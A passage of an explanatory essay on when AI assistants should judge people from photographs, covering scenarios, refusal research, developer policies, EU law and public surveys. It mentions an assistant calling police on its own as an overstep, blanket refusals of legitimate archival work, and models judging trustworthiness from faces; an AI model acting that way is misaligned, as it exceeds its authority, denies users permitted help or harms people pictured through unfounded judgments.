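Less urgent signs call for milder wording. If a user's eyes look yellow in a selfie, the cause may be a liver problem or warm lighting. The assistant can describe the colour, suggest checking it in daylight and recommend a doctor if it persists. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes a similar example without a picture, in which a user gets dizzy on standing up and the recommended reply lists common causes and when to see a doctor. OpenAI classes a flat diagnosis as a violation. "Many viewers would think you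 look ill" is worse than either reply, because it alarms the user without indicating what to check.

### A stranger at night

Fear makes the stakes rule less reliable. A woman sees a man on her doorbell camera at midnight and asks if he is dangerous. If a missed attack would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for calling him dangerous is a 1% probability. An assistant that applied the rule carelessly could call almost any man outside a door dangerous, whatever he looked like. The calculation also leaves out the harm a false alarm could do to the man. If she calls the police and describes him as threatening, he may face armed officers because he delivered a parcel to the wrong house.

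The assistant can resolve this by separating advice to her from claims about him. She should keep the door locked whether or not he looks dangerous, so the assistant does not need to judge him to help her. In a similar case from the same edition, someone lingers outside a frightened user's home and won't leave. The recommended reply sets out what to do, starting with the emergency services. A reply in which the assistant contacts the police on its own is an overstep. Neither reply comments on the stranger's character.

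What he is doing is much better evidence than his face. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user on video walks away from a lit stove, and the assistant should speak up only when black smoke comes from the pan. By analogy, it should raise an alarm if the man tries the door handle, but not if he just stands on the pavement. The description rule handles this well because a parcel, a uniform or a crowbar is visible. An impression report would do the most damage because it would present other people's fear to her as information. If those people fear black men more than white men, it would pass on their prejudice too.

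### Captioning a historical photograph

A blanket refusal is hard to defend when an archivist wants to catalogue old portraits. Clothes, medals and studio backdrops help to date a picture, and other records can confirm or correct the estimated date. Both the refusal rule and the description rule would exclude these inferences because they go beyond what is visible.

The best-known portrait of the Great Depression shows why a model should consult records before judging by appearance. Dorothea Lange photographed Florence Owens Thompson with her children in California in 1936. The Library of Congress title gives the place and describes her as a 32-year-old mother of seven. Lange had not recorded her name, and it became widely known only in the late 1970s. Thompson was Cherokee, but many people had assumed she was a typical white migrant. An assistant that captioned the picture from her face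 could easily have made the same mistake and overestimated her age.

A caption for a 1936 photograph of a woman can defensibly say "Many viewers see worry in her face", because the public's reaction is part of the picture's history, but nobody can now check whether she was worried at that moment. If a nineteenth-century police album labels a man a "criminal type", the caption should quote the label and attribute it to the album, and the archivist should not let an assistant restate it as a description of him.

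### Which rule to use when

No single rule gives the best reply in every case, but the rules can be combined. For almost any request, the assistant can safely start by describing what is visible. It can add how the person comes across when the user is asking about viewers' impressions, as with the profile picture. It should give a probability when someone has tested such judgments on similar people, as with age. Whether it should go further depends on the stakes, with harm to the person in the picture counting as much as benefit to the user. Declining is still right when the user asks whether someone is honest, as long as the assistant gives the lack of evidence as its reason.

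The combination is harder to test than a flat refusal because it relies on judgment. A developer can test a flat refusal with a list of forbidden questions, but it is much harder to test whether a model detects that a question about a photograph comes from a landlord.

### Whether a model would keep to a rule

Current models have trouble even with the simplest step, recognising that a picture does not contain the answer. Liu and colleagues also asked the 16 models they tested misleading questions about objects, such as whether two sculptures were metal or wood when the picture could not show it. The models handled between 2.6% and 38.9% of these questions correctly, so part of the problem is not specific to people or faces.

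In Liu and colleagues' own figures, the trade-off they describe between declining unsupported questions and answering harmless requests seems weak for judgments of people. Across the 16 models, the share of unsupported questions declined and the share of harmless requests answered had a correlation of about −.29, which could easily be chance with so few models. InternVL3-14B declined the most unsupported questions but still answered 83% of the harmless requests.

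A written instruction is also a fragile way to impose a rule. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction about harmful requests from before the question to after it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall refusal rate changed by less than one percentage point, but the model switched between answering and refusing on about 15% of the questions. Two landlords could get different responses to the same photograph because their apps arrange the text differently.

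The same researchers tried to change the behaviour by altering a model's internal activity. They averaged this activity over questions the model had refused, subtracted the average over questions it had answered, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed new questions. This increased refusals less than training did, but the effect carried over to different instructions, and the models did not start refusing everything. However, making a model more inclined to refuse is not the same as teaching it to detect missing evidence.

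### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) draws a useful distinction between two kinds of inference from a speaker's voice. An "ungrounded inference" is a claim that the audio could not support, for example about intelligence, personality or political views. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that a voice might plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for the first kind and hedge its answers to requests for the second. The share of correct responses in its test rose from 60% to 84%. Applied to pictures, this policy would refuse to judge honesty but allow a cautious estimate of age. In Lehr and colleagues' experiments, however, GPT-4o reliably judged trustworthiness from faces, so the policy did not protect people in photographs from such judgments.

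OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 addressed the matter through a privacy rule, which neither users nor developers could override, against answering requests for private or sensitive information about people. A correct guess that an applicant is gay or ill would come close to breaking this rule. A wrong guess fits another of OpenAI's concerns, "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person". But a judgment that an applicant looks dishonest reveals no private fact, so the privacy rule might not cover it.

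In the same edition's two housing examples, a model should help write an advertisement for a roommate but leave out "no white people", and it may include "no parents". A landlord who rejects people with stern faces excludes no group that the Spec lists as protected. But OpenAI also pledged not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and thousands of landlords relying on one model's reading of faces could produce something like that.

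OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, publishing the new edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The document now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these bear directly on photographs of strangers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Care would therefore cover the applicant as well as the landlord.

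These values are compatible with several of the five rules, but they can conflict with each other. Faithfulness to the landlord's wishes might favour an answer, while care for the applicant favours silence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. He also reports that the pledges against the gravest misuse are unchanged, and that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information when explaining the purpose of its strictest rules. Most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

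Anthropic and Google mainly set limits on how their models are used. Anthropic's usage policy of 2024 barred customers from using its models to rate individuals by their trustworthiness, to build systems that infer emotions, or to infer race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. The ban on rating trustworthiness comes closest to covering the landlord's request, though a single casual question is very different from a rating system. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 ruled out automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as housing and employment. This rule would not protect the applicant if the landlord read the assistant's reply and then rejected her himself, because he would have supervised the decision.

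### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bases some of its prohibitions on the kind of inference and others on the setting. It prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

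The Act's preamble makes a distinction similar to the one between description and judgment. Software that detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses the result to infer an emotion. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system may look for signs of fatigue in a driver.

The landlord is neither an employer nor a teacher, and honesty is not among the traits on the list, so these prohibitions do not cover him asking an assistant whether an applicant looks trustworthy. The ban on biometric sorting could apply if he asked it to work out her religion from her face, although her face is no better evidence of trustworthiness than of religion. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, may still restrict what he does with the answer.

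### What the public accepts

In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) asked 3,745 people without AI expertise to evaluate inferences that software might make from portraits. Some imagined that a company would use the results for advertising, and others for hiring. Participants rejected inferences about trustworthiness and likeability in both settings. They accepted inferences about gender and skin colour for advertising but not for hiring.

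They also wrote nearly 30,000 short justifications, which the researchers sorted into two broad types. Some people asked whether a face provides enough evidence for the inference, which resembles the probability rule. Others asked whether making the inference would do good or harm, which resembles the stakes rule. Participants rejected inferences about trustworthiness on both grounds, even when only an advertisement depended on them. The study did not ask about housing, but a decision about a flat is more like hiring than advertising, so its participants would probably not have wanted the landlord's assistant to answer.
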